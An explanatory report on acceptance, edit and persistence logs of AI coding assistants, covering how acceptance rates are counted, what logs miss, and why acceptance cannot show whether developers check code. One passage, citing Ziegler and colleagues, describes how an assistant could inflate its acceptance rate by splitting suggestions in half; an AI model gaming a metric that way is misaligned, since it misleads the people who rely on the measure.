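# Acceptance, Edit and Persistence Logs for AI Code Suggestions: What They Measure and What They Show About Checking

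## How coding assistants offer code and what they record

AI coding assistants write source code for software developers. They run on large language models, which are trained on huge quantities of text and code to predict what comes next, and they work inside or alongside the editor, the program in which the developer types. GitHub Copilot is among the best known; Amazon, GitLab and Anthropic sell competing tools. When an assistant suggests a piece of code, which the developer can accept or reject, it usually logs the event. The resulting record, called telemetry, is a time-stamped list of events that the tool sends to its maker, the developer's employer or researchers.

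GitHub's *Glossary* (2024) recommends several measures from these logs to organisations that want to know what Copilot does for them. One is the acceptance rate, the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown. The usual reasoning is that a tool does more good when it contributes more code. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022), a GitHub study, notes that this reasoning is not obviously valid, but supports the rate for coarse monitoring based on its results.

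A more basic difficulty is that developers can take code without checking it. Checking is any act by which a developer finds out whether code is right, such as reading, running or testing it. Trust is an attitude, the willingness to depend on a tool. Reliance is behaviour, the use of a tool's output whether or not the developer trusts it or has checked it. Acceptance logs record reliance more or less directly, but a high acceptance rate does not show whether developers check the code. It can come from developers who check carefully and find most of the code worth taking, or from developers who do not check at all.

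### Three ways for code to reach the developer

An inline completion, also called ghost text, is a suggestion that appears in grey at the cursor while the developer types. It may finish the current line or supply a whole block of code. In Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's widely used editor, Tab accepts the suggestion and Escape dismisses it. The VS Code documentation also describes a shortcut that accepts only the next word. The editor also offers "next edit suggestions", which propose a change at the cursor or elsewhere in the file based on the developer's latest edits. The first press of Tab moves the cursor to the proposed change, and another press accepts it.

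Accepting an inline completion therefore means pressing a key to insert all or part of the suggested text. GitHub counts partial and full acceptances together. The developer may not be finished with the code at that point, since the VS Code instructions call for running the relevant tests before relying on an accepted suggestion.

In chat, the developer types a question or request into a panel, and the assistant replies with prose and code blocks, which stay in the panel until the developer moves them. GitHub counts an acceptance when the developer uses one of the built-in controls: apply to file, insert at cursor, insert into terminal, or the Copy button. Selecting the code with the mouse and pressing Ctrl+C does not count, so two developers can move the same block into the same file and leave different records. Clicking Copy counts as an acceptance even if the developer then pastes the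 code into an email.

The third route is the agent edit. A coding agent takes a request, such as adding input validation to a sign-up form, then edits files and runs commands over many steps. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* states that Copilot's agent does not follow a "suggest then accept" flow and often edits several files without the user explicitly accepting the changes. The sample record on that page has an entry for agent edits with 2,342 lines added, 947 lines deleted and an acceptance count of zero.

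Some products have a step that resembles acceptance, but its meaning varies. VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes* describes Keep and Undo buttons for edits by the Copilot agent. The edits are on disk before the developer presses either button, so a test run at that point already uses the new code. Undo reverts the edits, while Keep only clears their "pending review" mark. That mark also disappears when the developer stages the changes, which is the step before saving them to the project's history, and one older type of session has a setting that keeps edits automatically after a delay. VS Code's separate window for managing agents has a "Mark as Reviewed" control for each file, and the mark lapses if anyone changes the file again. This control comes closer to recording checking than anything else in these interfaces, but it registers only a click, not whether the developer read the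 code.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission to use its editing tool before it makes an edit, and the log stores "accept" or "reject" together with a source. Anthropic lists several sources for a person's answer to a prompt and another, "config", for decisions the software makes without asking because a setting, a saved rule or the current permission mode already covers the case. An "accept" in this log may therefore involve no human act. Such cases have become ordinary. Since August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check has replaced the prompts by default in new sessions on several subscription plans.

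### From the editor to the project's history

Developers add code from their own machines to a shared project through version control, software that stores the project's successive states. Four version control terms recur in research on AI-written code.

- A commit is a saved snapshot of the project's files, with an author, a date and a short message.
- A diff is a line-by-line list of what one version adds and removes compared with another.
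- A pull request is a proposal to bring one or more commits into the shared code, and colleagues can read the diff and comment before they agree.
- A merge is the step that combines those commits with the shared code.

The editor's log and the project's history are separate records. Pressing Keep in VS Code neither stages nor commits anything, and an ordinary commit records who made it but not which lines came from a tool. Anyone tracing an accepted suggestion to a later bug has to join the two records. Agents make this a little easier because they often commit code themselves. Claude Code counts the commits and pull requests it creates, and organisations can turn on more detailed logging that includes each commit's identifier.

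### One completion, event by event

Suppose a developer is writing a Python function that returns the average of a list of numbers. She types the function's first line, presses Enter and pauses.

The pause creates what Ziegler and colleagues call an opportunity, a moment when the editor and the assistant's plug-in determine by rules of thumb that a completion might be appropriate. A pause with the cursor in the middle of a word would not count.

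VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025), published when Microsoft released the source code of this feature, describes several shortcuts that the software tries before sending a request to the model. If the developer is typing out the previous suggestion, the software keeps showing it. Otherwise, it looks for a stored suggestion to reuse, and then for a request from the previous keystroke that is still running. If all of these fail, it collects context from the current file, other open files and the wider workspace, and sends the model a new prompt. It then adjusts the model's output to the file's indentation and syntax, and determines whether to display one line or several. In 2022, Copilot also dropped a request if the developer had moved on before the model was ready. The number of suggestions "shown" thus depends partly on engineering choices, which is a reason for caution when comparing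 counts across tools or versions of one tool.

In the example, the model returns a single line, `return sum(xs) / len(xs)`, and the editor displays it in grey. The log records a "shown" event. When the developer presses Tab, the log records an "accepted" event.

Logging can continue after a suggestion is accepted. In 2022, Copilot compared the accepted text with the contents of the file after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds. It counted a completion as unchanged if the text was still identical, and as mostly unchanged if the edit distance (the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another) was less than 33%.

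Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, put the log into a compact form. They worked with Copilot telemetry from 535 programmers and wrote every event as a tuple, an ordered list of four items:

(*tᵢ*, *Aᵢ*, *Pᵢ*, *Sᵢ*)

Here *tᵢ* is the time of event number *i*, measured from the start of the session; *Aᵢ* is the action, which is "shown", "accepted" or "rejected"; *Pᵢ* is the prompt that went to the model; and *Sᵢ* is the suggestion that came back. A whole session is a list of such tuples. Analysts often reduce the prompt and the suggestion to features, such as the programming language or the number of characters, and some logs hold only features to begin with. An older version of GitLab's *Code Suggestions data usage* lists the language, the editor, the time a suggestion stayed on screen, and the lengths of the prompt and of the suffix (the code after the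 cursor). With invented numbers, the session above might continue like this:

| Time (seconds) | Action | Prompt features | Suggestion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.2 | shown | Python, 310 characters | 1 line, 24 characters |
| 43.0 | accepted | Python, 310 characters | 1 line, 24 characters |
| 57.5 | shown | Python, 402 characters | 4 lines, 131 characters |
| 58.1 | rejected | Python, 402 characters | 4 lines, 131 characters |

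The accepted line fails on an empty list because it divides by zero. The log rows would be the same whether the developer saw this in the 1.8 seconds before she pressed Tab and knew that her lists are never empty, or did not read past the word `return`.

The rejection in the last row is even weaker evidence, since it probably records no decision. In the data that Mozannar and colleagues used, continuing to type triggers the "reject" action, and Microsoft tells users of Copilot in Visual Studio to reject suggestions the same way. A developer who studies four lines and finds a mistake produces the same event as one who was typing too fast to notice the suggestion.

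Some newer interfaces distinguish more outcomes than acceptance and rejection. In Microsoft's programming interface for VS Code, a suggestion can be accepted, rejected or ignored. Accepting and rejecting both require an explicit action. For an ignored suggestion, the interface also reports whether a newer one replaced it and whether the developer's typing departed from it. For its Amazon Q assistant, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, separately counts inline chat suggestions that users abandoned by continuing to work without accepting or rejecting them. A log with only two outcomes counts ignored and abandoned suggestions as rejected, so rejection figures from different products may not describe the same behaviour.

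Researchers outside the vendors sometimes build their own logging tools for this reason. *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), a study of Amazon's earlier assistant, first observed ten participants to find out which interactions were worth capturing, then built a telemetry plug-in to collect detailed data from ten more.

### What happens between the entries

Even a detailed log records only events at particular times. Mozannar and colleagues point out that telemetry misses what the programmer does or thinks between time stamps, such as reading the suggestion, planning the next function or looking something up in the documentation. They call this the programmer's latent state, and in earlier work they had to use video and interviews to study it.

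The gap between "shown" and the next event is not a reliable measure of reading time, because a twenty-second pause could be careful reading or a telephone call. The same group tried to predict the length of the gap from the prompt and the suggestion, and their best model reached an *R²* of 0.13, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The code on the screen therefore accounts for very little of the variation in how long people pause.

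Completion logs also don't record when a developer runs a program or a test. The events that Ziegler and colleagues list cover only opportunities, suggestions shown and accepted, characters accepted, text left unchanged and hours of active use. Agent logs hold more because the agent itself runs commands. Anthropic records whether each of Claude Code's tool calls succeeded and how long it took, and can record the full command if an organisation asks for it. A test that the agent runs is therefore logged, but the logs don't show whether the developer read the result or ran a test herself in a separate terminal.

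Records of code changes can also be incomplete. VS Code's list of pending agent edits leaves out changes that an agent makes through terminal commands or scripts, which developers should review separately, according to the VS Code guide. Better labels for the origin of text would only partly fix this. Microsoft has defined a field that marks the source of each change to a document, for example "inline-completion" or "chat-edit". An analyst could use it to see where the text came from, but not whether anyone had read it.

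The editor's log also doesn't record what a developer does in another window. A developer may accept forty suggestions in an afternoon without a second look, then open the pull request in a browser the next morning and review the diff line by line. Her editor's log for that afternoon could contain the same events as the log of a colleague who never looked at the code again.

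## How acceptance rate is computed and what moves it

Companies that compute an acceptance rate differ in which suggestions they count as accepted and which they count as shown. These differences can raise the rate from 22% to 37% without any change in what developers did.

### Suggestions, lines and characters

The usual acceptance rate is the share of suggestions accepted, so a closing bracket counts as much as a forty-line function. A per-line rate divides lines accepted by lines shown, as in *Lines Accepted*, a help page from the analytics vendor Software.com. A per-character rate does the same with characters.

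Suppose an assistant shows ten suggestions. Eight are single lines of 25 characters each, and two are ten-line blocks of 300 characters each. The developer accepts four of the single lines and neither block. The acceptance rate is 40% per suggestion (4 of 10), 14% per line (4 of 28) and 12.5% per character (100 of 800).

Developers sometimes accept long suggestions more often than short ones. Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (2022) reports that Google's developers accepted 34% of multi-line suggestions and 25% of single-line ones. Showing a larger share of long suggestions can therefore raise or lower a tool's per-suggestion acceptance rate.

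Dividing lines added by lines suggested in Copilot's exported data can overstate the per-line acceptance rate, because GitHub counts agent edits only in lines added. If Copilot suggests 1,000 lines, the developer accepts 300 and an agent writes another 2,000, the calculation gives 230% instead of 30%.

Partial acceptance complicates all three versions. If a developer accepts word by word and takes 12 characters of a 60-character suggestion, GitHub's log records one acceptance, while a per-character rate counts only a fifth of the text. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used logs from a large technology company that recorded both whether each suggestion was accepted and what share of its length was accepted. Averaged for each developer, the two measures had a correlation above 0.8, and the researchers dropped the share as redundant.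 A high correlation would be expected if developers there mostly took the whole suggestion or none of it.

Ziegler and colleagues describe how an assistant could raise its acceptance rate by cutting every suggestion in half and offering the second half only after the developer accepts the first. Say developers accept 25 of 100 whole suggestions. With halves, they would accept 25 of 100 first halves and probably all 25 of the second halves that follow. The rate would rise from 25% to 40% (50 of 125), although the same code ends up in the file. Counting characters instead of suggestions does not fix this, because the second halves of rejected suggestions are never shown and so are not counted.

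### Which suggestions count as shown

Many suggestions appear between two keystrokes and vanish before anyone could read them. Suppose an assistant shows 1,000 suggestions, developers accept 220, and 400 of the rejected ones disappear within 750 milliseconds. The acceptance rate is 220 / 1,000 = 22% if the calculation includes those 400, and 220 / 600 = 36.7% if it excludes them.

Google and Meta both count only suggestions displayed for at least 750 milliseconds. Murali, Maddila and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale*, a study of Meta's internal assistant CodeCompose, that this minimum ensures developers had a chance to see and comprehend the suggestion. Three quarters of a second is long enough to notice grey text and perhaps read a short line, but hardly long enough to work through a ten-line block, so suggestions that meet the threshold may still have gone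 unread.

Meta and Google use the same threshold but apply it differently. Meta counted only suggestions that stayed on the screen for at least 750 milliseconds. Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, apply the minimum at Google only to rejections, so a very fast acceptance still counts. If 20 of the 220 acceptances above came in under 750 milliseconds, Google's rule would still give 36.7%, while Meta's would give 200 / 580 = 34.5%. Meta's rule drops those 20 acceptances, which matter for the question of checking because they left the developer the least time to read.

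The denominator can also include cases where no suggestion was shown, which lowers the rate. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of JetBrains code editors are shown only 31% of the completions generated for them and accept 31% of those, or about 10% of all completions generated. In the 2022 Copilot data, the average user had 13,085 opportunities for a suggestion, saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504, which is 27% of suggestions shown and 4% of opportunities.

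*The Golden Metrics*, a post by Nick for the competing assistant Codeium, argues for measuring a tool against all its opportunities to make a suggestion, not only the suggestions it shows. A tool that shows nothing in difficult places raises its acceptance rate but contributes less code. For example, developers accept completions in the middle of a line less often, yet these made up about a third of opportunities in Codeium's telemetry. The post proposes measuring characters per opportunity, which multiplies the acceptance rate by the share of opportunities that lead to a visible suggestion and by the average length of an accepted suggestion. Codeium had a product to sell and scored itself at 1.27 characters per opportunity, so its remarks about rivals deserve caution, but its argument for using opportunities as the denominator is still sound.

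### Pooled and averaged rates

A team's rate also depends on how the analyst combines its members' data. If one developer accepts 180 of 900 suggestions (20%) and another accepts 60 of 100 (60%), pooling their suggestions gives 240 of 1,000, or 24%, while averaging their two rates gives 40%. The pooled rate is lower because it weights each suggestion equally, and the first developer received most of them, whereas the average weights each developer equally.

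In the 2022 Copilot data, the method of averaging made little difference. The pooled rate was 27%, the mean of the personal rates was 26% and the median was 24%. In a small team, one person's absence can change the pooled rate a lot. If the first developer in the example goes on holiday, the pooled rate rises from 24% to 60%, though neither person has changed how they treat suggestions.

### The share of code that came from completions

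Some companies report the fraction of all new code that came from completions, either alongside the acceptance rate or in place of it. JetBrains calls its version the ratio of completed code. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Nazarov and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the model behind JetBrains's cloud completion, defines it as the characters inserted by completion divided by all the characters written in the editor. The ratio overstates the AI's share because the numerator includes the editor's built-in completion, which offered lists of names long before language models.

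Google's equivalent, the fraction of code written by machine learning, has only AI suggestions in the numerator:

accepted AI characters / (typed characters + pasted characters + accepted AI characters)

The formula excludes pastes of 1,000 characters or more and pastes of whole files. Over four weeks in March 2025, Tabachnyk and colleagues measured 28.7% with this formula. Leaving all pastes out of the denominator raised the figure to 70.6%. So of every 100 characters the formula counted, about 29 came from AI suggestions, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting.

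Google's figures can be compared over time only if they use the same formula. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reported a share of 50%, excluding pastes. The comparable figure for 2025 is 70.6%, a large rise. The 28.7% figure uses a different formula, so comparing it with the 50% would wrongly suggest a steep fall.

A high share does not show what developers did with the code after accepting it. In Google's formula, a character that the developer accepts and deletes a minute later stays in the numerator.

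### Published rates and their counting rules

| Assistant and period | Acceptance rate | Which suggestions count | Share of code | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, early 2022 | 27% | All shown, survey respondents only | Not given | Ziegler and colleagues |
| Google internal, 2022 | 25% single-line, 34% multi-line | Visible for over 750 ms | 2.6% and 0.6% of code added | Google Research |
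| Meta CodeCompose, 2023 | 22% | Visible for at least 750 ms | 8%, without large pastes | Murali and colleagues |
| Google internal, 2024 | 37% | Visible for over 750 ms while the user is not typing | 50%, without pastes | Chandra and Tabachnyk |
| Google internal, March 2025 | 45% | Acceptances, plus rejections visible for at least 750 ms | 28.7% with pastes, 70.6% without | Tabachnyk and colleagues |
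| JetBrains cloud completion, 2026 paper | 31% | All shown | Not given | de Moor and colleagues |

These are historical figures for particular tools. Murali and colleagues call Meta's 22% comparable to the rates at Google and GitHub, but GitHub's Copilot figure counts suggestions that were shown only briefly, and Meta's does not. Meta's rate would almost certainly have been lower if it had counted them too.

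The Copilot figure has a different weakness because it covers only people who answered an emailed survey. Ziegler and colleagues found that these respondents accepted slightly more suggestions than users overall. Among all users in the United States over the same weeks, the average acceptance rate ranged from 21% to 24%, depending on the time of the week.

GitHub's more recent announcement, *The road to better completions*, is even harder to place on this scale because it credits a new model with a "12% higher acceptance rate" without giving the starting rate. From a starting rate of 30%, a 12% relative increase would give 33.6%, while an increase of 12 percentage points would give 42%.

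Buyers nonetheless use acceptance rate to choose between products. Sabrina Farmer, GitLab's chief technology officer, told LeadDev's *The rise* (2025) that it is the measure that currently allows a like-for-like comparison, though the article adds that the rate depends on developers' own choices. A company can make such a comparison, at least for similar work, if it logs both assistants under the same rule, but vendors' published percentages do not support one.

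### The 2022 study of Copilot and perceived productivity

Much of the confidence in acceptance rate goes back to a study by Ziegler and colleagues. They emailed 17,420 users of Copilot's free technical preview and asked how much they agreed with twelve statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot." They scored each answer from 1 to 5 and used each respondent's average as the measure of perceived productivity. They then matched the answers to four weeks of telemetry.

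The paper's introduction mentions 2,631 survey responses, while its methods section reports 2,047 that the researchers could match to usage logs. The 2,047 figure applies to anything that involves the logs, though the correlations use slightly fewer people, with 1,780 for acceptance rate.

Of all the measures tested, acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with perceived productivity, at 0.24. A linear relationship with acceptance rate therefore accounts for about 6% (0.24 squared) of the variation in how productive people felt. A manager could reasonably use the rate to follow a large group of users, but it would be a poor guide to any one of them.

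Measures of retention, meaning whether accepted code was still there seconds or minutes later, correlated less strongly. The share of shown suggestions that developers accepted and left mostly unchanged for 30 seconds had a correlation of 0.23, practically the same as acceptance rate. For suggestions left wholly unchanged for ten minutes, it was 0.17. Both measures include acceptance, since a developer must accept a suggestion before it can remain. The researchers also divided by accepted suggestions to isolate what happened afterwards, and those correlations ranged from zero to 0.07. Ziegler and colleagues were surprised at first, then reasoned that a rough template worth reworking can help more than a perfect line that saves a few keystrokes.

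GitHub's *Research*, the company's summary for a general audience, says the rate captures how many suggestions developers find "promising enough to accept". This standard is lower than correctness and fits the data better. None of the twelve survey statements asks whether the respondent reads or tests the code, so the study cannot show whether higher acceptance goes with more checking or less. It also cannot establish that accepting more suggestions makes developers more productive, since routine work, for instance, could raise both a developer's acceptance rate and how productive she feels. The researchers acknowledge this limit, giving the example of a faulty Tab key that accepts 80% of suggestions by accident without benefiting anyone. They also cite an experiment in which developers liked Copilot but did not finish tasks measurably faster.

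### What moves the rate apart from correctness

GitHub's current guidance goes further than the 2022 study. GitHub recommends that managers who want to know whether developers trust Copilot's output look at trends in acceptance rate, and it interprets a rising rate with steady daily use as growing trust and value. That interpretation requires other influences on the rate to stay fairly constant, but several of them do not.

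Acceptance rate also varies by programming language. Copilot users in 2022 accepted a larger share of suggestions in JavaScript and Python than in TypeScript. At Meta, the rate ranged from 17% for Rust to 22% for Python and for Hack, Meta's own language. Meta's data do not clearly show that higher rates come from better suggestions. Before release, Murali and colleagues hid lines of existing code, and the model exactly reproduced 52% of them in Flow, a typed form of JavaScript, and 40% in C++. After release, developers accepted 18% of suggestions in Flow and 20% in C++. This reversal is suggestive at best, because exact reproduction is a strict test and the hidden lines may differ from what developers were writing, but it shows that a model's measured accuracy and its acceptance rate can rank languages differently.

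Copilot users in the US accepted 23.5% of suggestions at weekends, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 21.2% during working hours. People might be more relaxed and less careful in the evening, or different people might be programming then. Ziegler and colleagues used a regression, a statistical model that estimates each factor's contribution separately, and found that most of the variation came from who was working and whether they were working at their usual times. Whether a suggestion came on a weekday made a difference of only 0.4 percentage points. Users whose activity was most concentrated on weekdays had rates about 3.5 points lower than users whose activity was least concentrated on weekdays, whatever the day. People also accepted somewhat more suggestions at the times when they usually worked.

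**The developer and the project.** Jiang and colleagues analysed about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers on 12 projects over six months. They compared accepted and rejected suggestions on dozens of features and kept the features where the difference was statistically significant and more than negligible. Accepted suggestions tended to go to developers who had accepted more in the previous week, on projects where acceptance had been common. Those projects also had less code before the cursor on average, which may mean their files were newer. Time of day and whether it was a working day made no material difference, which matches the regression on Copilot users.

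Hardly any feature of the individual suggestion was significantly associated with acceptance. Its length, its similarity to the code above it and its generation time were not, and neither was the amount of code before the cursor when it appeared. The paper argues that developers will wait for better code, because accepted suggestions were associated with longer generation times. But that association appears only in the averages for developers and projects, not at the level of individual suggestions.

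The researchers then trained a small neural network on the earliest 80% of the logs to predict acceptance before a suggestion appears. Its twelve inputs describe the developer's recent history, the project's recent history and the editor version, but not the suggested code. On the remaining logs, the network was right 97.3% of the time. The paper's other scores imply that developers accepted only about a tenth of these test suggestions, so a program that always predicted rejection would have been right about 90% of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, where guessing would score 50%, the network still scored 92.2%.

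At this company, one could usually predict whether a developer would accept a suggestion without looking at the suggestion. The inputs to the prediction may still reflect correctness indirectly. The most useful input was the editor version, which the company says tracks the version of the underlying model. Developers on older versions accepted more, which the company attributes to the model's code becoming less relevant as libraries changed. A developer's past acceptance rate could likewise be high because the model handles their kind of code well. With only 113 developers, the network may also have learned to recognise a few people with extreme habits.

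Acceptance rate also varies with experience. ITPro's *GitHub: 30% of Copilot coding suggestions are accepted* describes a later GitHub analysis that sorted developers by their GitHub activity before they used Copilot. The less active group accepted 31.9% of suggestions, and the most active group accepted 26.2%. Experienced developers may examine suggestions more critically, or they may work on harder code.

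The interface also affects acceptance rate. Google's engineers changed how their software stored and reused suggestions so that they appeared sooner and stayed stable on the screen as the developer typed. Acceptance rose by 17%, and the share of code from AI rose by 41%. Filters that choose which suggestions to display, trained on past acceptances, can also raise the rate, and did so by a third or more in JetBrains's tests.

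The key used to accept suggestions also affects the acceptance rate. Because Tab also indents a line, a programmer trying to indent can accidentally accept a suggestion that appears just before the keypress. In *Full Line Code Completion* (2024), Semenkin, Bibaev and colleagues describe a delay they built into JetBrains's offline assistant to prevent this. Without such a delay, a log would count these accidents as acceptances.

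Acceptance rate probably also depends on whether the developer asked for the code. Google's Transform Code feature rewrites selected code after a typed request, and developers accept 68% of its proposals, compared with 45% of completions that appear without a request. The two features do different jobs, so the request is only one possible reason for the gap.

The cleanest evidence on presentation comes from an experiment with the same feature, in which Google randomly assigned developers to see proposed edits in either the old format or a new one that highlighted only the lines that had really changed and labelled moved lines. The model stayed the same. With the new format, acceptance rose by 2.2%, and by 4.5% for larger edits, while the time developers spent reviewing fell by 7%. Clearer formatting may have helped developers understand each edit faster. It may also have made the edits look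 tidier and so less in need of a close reading. Either effect would raise acceptance and reduce review time.

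## Why the same acceptance rate can come from checking or from not checking

How checking affects the acceptance rate depends on five quantities:

- *q* is the share of suggestions that are correct, meaning right for what the developer is trying to do.
- *v* is the chance that the developer checks a suggestion before deciding on it.
- *h* is the chance that she accepts a correct suggestion after checking it.
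- *m* is the chance that she accepts a wrong suggestion after checking it, because she misses the mistake.
- *u* is the chance that she accepts a suggestion she has not checked.

The acceptance rate *A* is then

*A* = *v*[*qh* + (1 − *q*)*m*] + (1 − *v*)*u*

The part in square brackets is her acceptance rate for the suggestions she checks. The last term covers the suggestions she does not check, where correctness does not affect her decision. The log gives only *A*, and many combinations of the five quantities produce the same *A*.

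### Two developers with a rate of 80%

Suppose 85% of an assistant's suggestions are correct and two developers each see 1,000 of them. The first never checks, and accepts 80% of correct and wrong suggestions alike. She accepts 800, of which 120 (15%) are wrong. The second checks every suggestion, then accepts 92% of the correct ones and 12% of the wrong ones. He accepts 782 correct suggestions (0.92 × 850) and 18 wrong ones (0.12 × 150). His total is also 800, but only about 2% of those are wrong.

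These numbers are illustrative, and real acceptance rates for inline completions are much lower. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025), for instance, cites a deployment at the company ZoomInfo where developers accepted about a third of Copilot's suggestions.

A developer could also switch from one of these habits to the other without changing her acceptance rate. If she checked half of her suggestions as carefully as the second developer and treated the rest like the first, her rate would still be 80%, and 8.6% of what she accepted would be wrong. More checking raises *A* if a developer accepts checked suggestions more often than unchecked ones, and lowers it if less often. A company that persuades its developers to check more therefore cannot predict whether its acceptance rate will rise or fall. Planting unsuitable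 suggestions, as the student editor in *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) does, could distinguish the two developers, since the first would accept 80% of the planted suggestions and the second 12%.

The formula counts only checks made before the keypress, so a developer who accepts first and examines the code afterwards counts as not checking. It also uses a single *v* for all suggestions, although developers probably check some kinds more than others. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites research showing that people rely on AI more when checking its output takes more effort. If developers skip checking complicated suggestions, and those are also wrong more often, more mistakes get through than an average *v* would imply.

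A programmer can accept a suggestion quickly and still have checked it. *Grounded Copilot* (2022) distinguishes two ways of working with Copilot, acceleration and exploration. In acceleration, the programmer already knows what to write and uses Copilot to write it faster. In the paper's opening example, a programmer accepts a short command for splitting text because he already meant to type it. Comparing a suggestion with a line already in mind is a quick check. In exploration, the programmer uses Copilot to find an approach or an unfamiliar command. A proper check then takes longer because there is no intended line to compare the suggestion with.

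### Checking that misses mistakes

A developer who checks everything may still accept many wrong suggestions, because *m* can be large. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) measured something close to *h* and *m* in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a statement in code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. Each of 86 Python programmers saw ten functions, each with an AI-written assertion about its result, and judged whether the assertion was correct. For a function that returned the elements two lists had in common, without repeats, the wrong assertion looked plausible but failed on some correct results when the first list contained a duplicate.

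The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, so they missed about half of the mistakes. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. If 85% of suggestions were correct and a developer checked every one with this accuracy, she would accept 71% of them, and 11% of those she accepted would be wrong. Without any checking, 15% of the suggestions she accepted would be wrong.

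That calculation probably understates what developers can do with ordinary completions. Assertions are dense logical statements, and the participants were answering a survey, not working on their own projects, where they could run the code. Still, the result shows that we could not work out how many mistakes a developer accepts from *v* alone.

Explanations from the tool may not help either. In the same experiment, comments describing the assertions brought no overall improvement. Programmers judged less accurately with poor comments than with good ones, yet those who saw poor comments felt more confident than those who saw none. Checking can also be less effective when code is more complex. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision to a piece of code. They accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Labelling the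 code as written by a human or an AI had no statistically supported effect.

### Low rates and rising rates

A low acceptance rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose 40% of suggestions are correct and two developers each accept 30% of them all. One ignores most suggestions without reading them and accepts the others without looking closely, so 60% of what she accepts is wrong. The other checks everything and accepts 69% of the correct suggestions and 4% of the wrong ones, so 8% of what he accepts is wrong. A third developer, using a tool whose suggestions are correct 85% of the time, could also accept only 30% because she rejects nearly two thirds of the correct ones.

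*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) provides some evidence of this kind of caution. Programmers doubted correct suggestions on tasks they knew but were not fluent in, such as connecting to a MySQL database, and often wanted outside confirmation. Developers may also hold back from accepting a suggestion because they cannot check it. In *Identifying the Factors that Influence Trust in AI Code Completion* (Brown, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2024), one Google developer interviewed had very low trust in a C++ suggestion because they did not know the language well enough to tell whether it was good.

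Researchers also interpret low acceptance rates differently. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) states that users ignore about two thirds of the completions they are shown, while Jiang and colleagues describe a similar share as rejected and unhelpful. In many logs, ignored and rejected completions look the same.

A rise in the acceptance rate may come from a better model or from less checking. The developer who checks every suggestion and accepts 80% would accept 88% if a new model raised the share of correct suggestions from 85% to 95%, even though he checks exactly as before. With the old model, he would also reach 88% if he stopped checking half of the suggestions and accepted 96% of the unchecked ones.

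| Situation | Suggestions correct | Suggestions checked | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 85% | 100% | 80% | 2.3% |
| Better model | 95% | 100% | 88% | 0.7% |
| Less checking | 85% | 50% | 88% | 9.2% |

A better model would not change the acceptance rate of a developer who never checks suggestions, at least until she noticed the improvement and began accepting more.

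GitHub interprets the 12% higher acceptance rate of its newer completion model as a sign that developers find the model's suggestions useful more often. The company compares models in A/B tests, which show different versions to different groups of users over the same period. If GitHub assigns users randomly, the groups should start with similar checking habits, so the model probably caused any difference in their acceptance rates. Developers could still be accepting more of the new model's code either because it is correct more often or because it merely looks more convincing.

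### Whether acceptance measures trust

Some studies of coding assistants treat accepted suggestions as a sign of trust. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* that this is a mistake, because trust is an attitude and acceptance is a behaviour. They draw on a widely used model by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), which defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. Some philosophers take the stricter view that monitoring leaves little room for trust, since a person who monitors someone can be disappointed by them but not betrayed. By that standard, the two developers with the 80% rate are near opposites, because the first depends on the tool completely and the second takes nothing on trust.

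Developers may also accept code for reasons that have little to do with their opinion of the tool, such as time pressure. Baltes and colleagues describe "trust laundering", in which a developer who doubts the assistant's code relies on the team's tests and reviews to catch any problems. The consequences of a bug also tend to come later and fall on other people, including reviewers, security teams and users. All of these could raise *u* in the formula while the developer's trust in the assistant stayed the same.

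Their other main objection concerns calibration, the match between a person's trust and the tool's reliability. Even if acceptance measured trust perfectly, it would not show whether the tool was reliable enough to justify that trust. This is perhaps the more serious objection for anyone interested in checking, because it would still apply even if researchers agreed to define trust as acceptance.

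Baltes and colleagues support their criticism with a review of 2,670 papers published in leading software engineering conferences and journals from 2022 to 2024. Of these, 58 mentioned trust in the title or abstract, three of the 58 defined it, and one used an established model of trust. These counts are good evidence that software engineering researchers rarely define trust, but they do not show how many papers equate it with acceptance. As evidence that some do, Baltes and colleagues cite a few studies with co-authors at companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

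*Mapping the Trust Terrain* (Khati, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that researchers define trust loosely and measure it inconsistently. Yet its example of a typical trust relation is a developer accepting or rejecting a snippet from Copilot.

Survey answers suggest that people can use a tool without trusting it much. Global Finance's *Developers On AI* reports results from DORA, Google's research programme on software development. Of the respondents, 24% trusted AI "a lot" or "a great deal" and 30% trusted it "a little" or "not at all". Google's Ryan Salva concluded that many respondents found AI output useful even though they didn't fully trust it.

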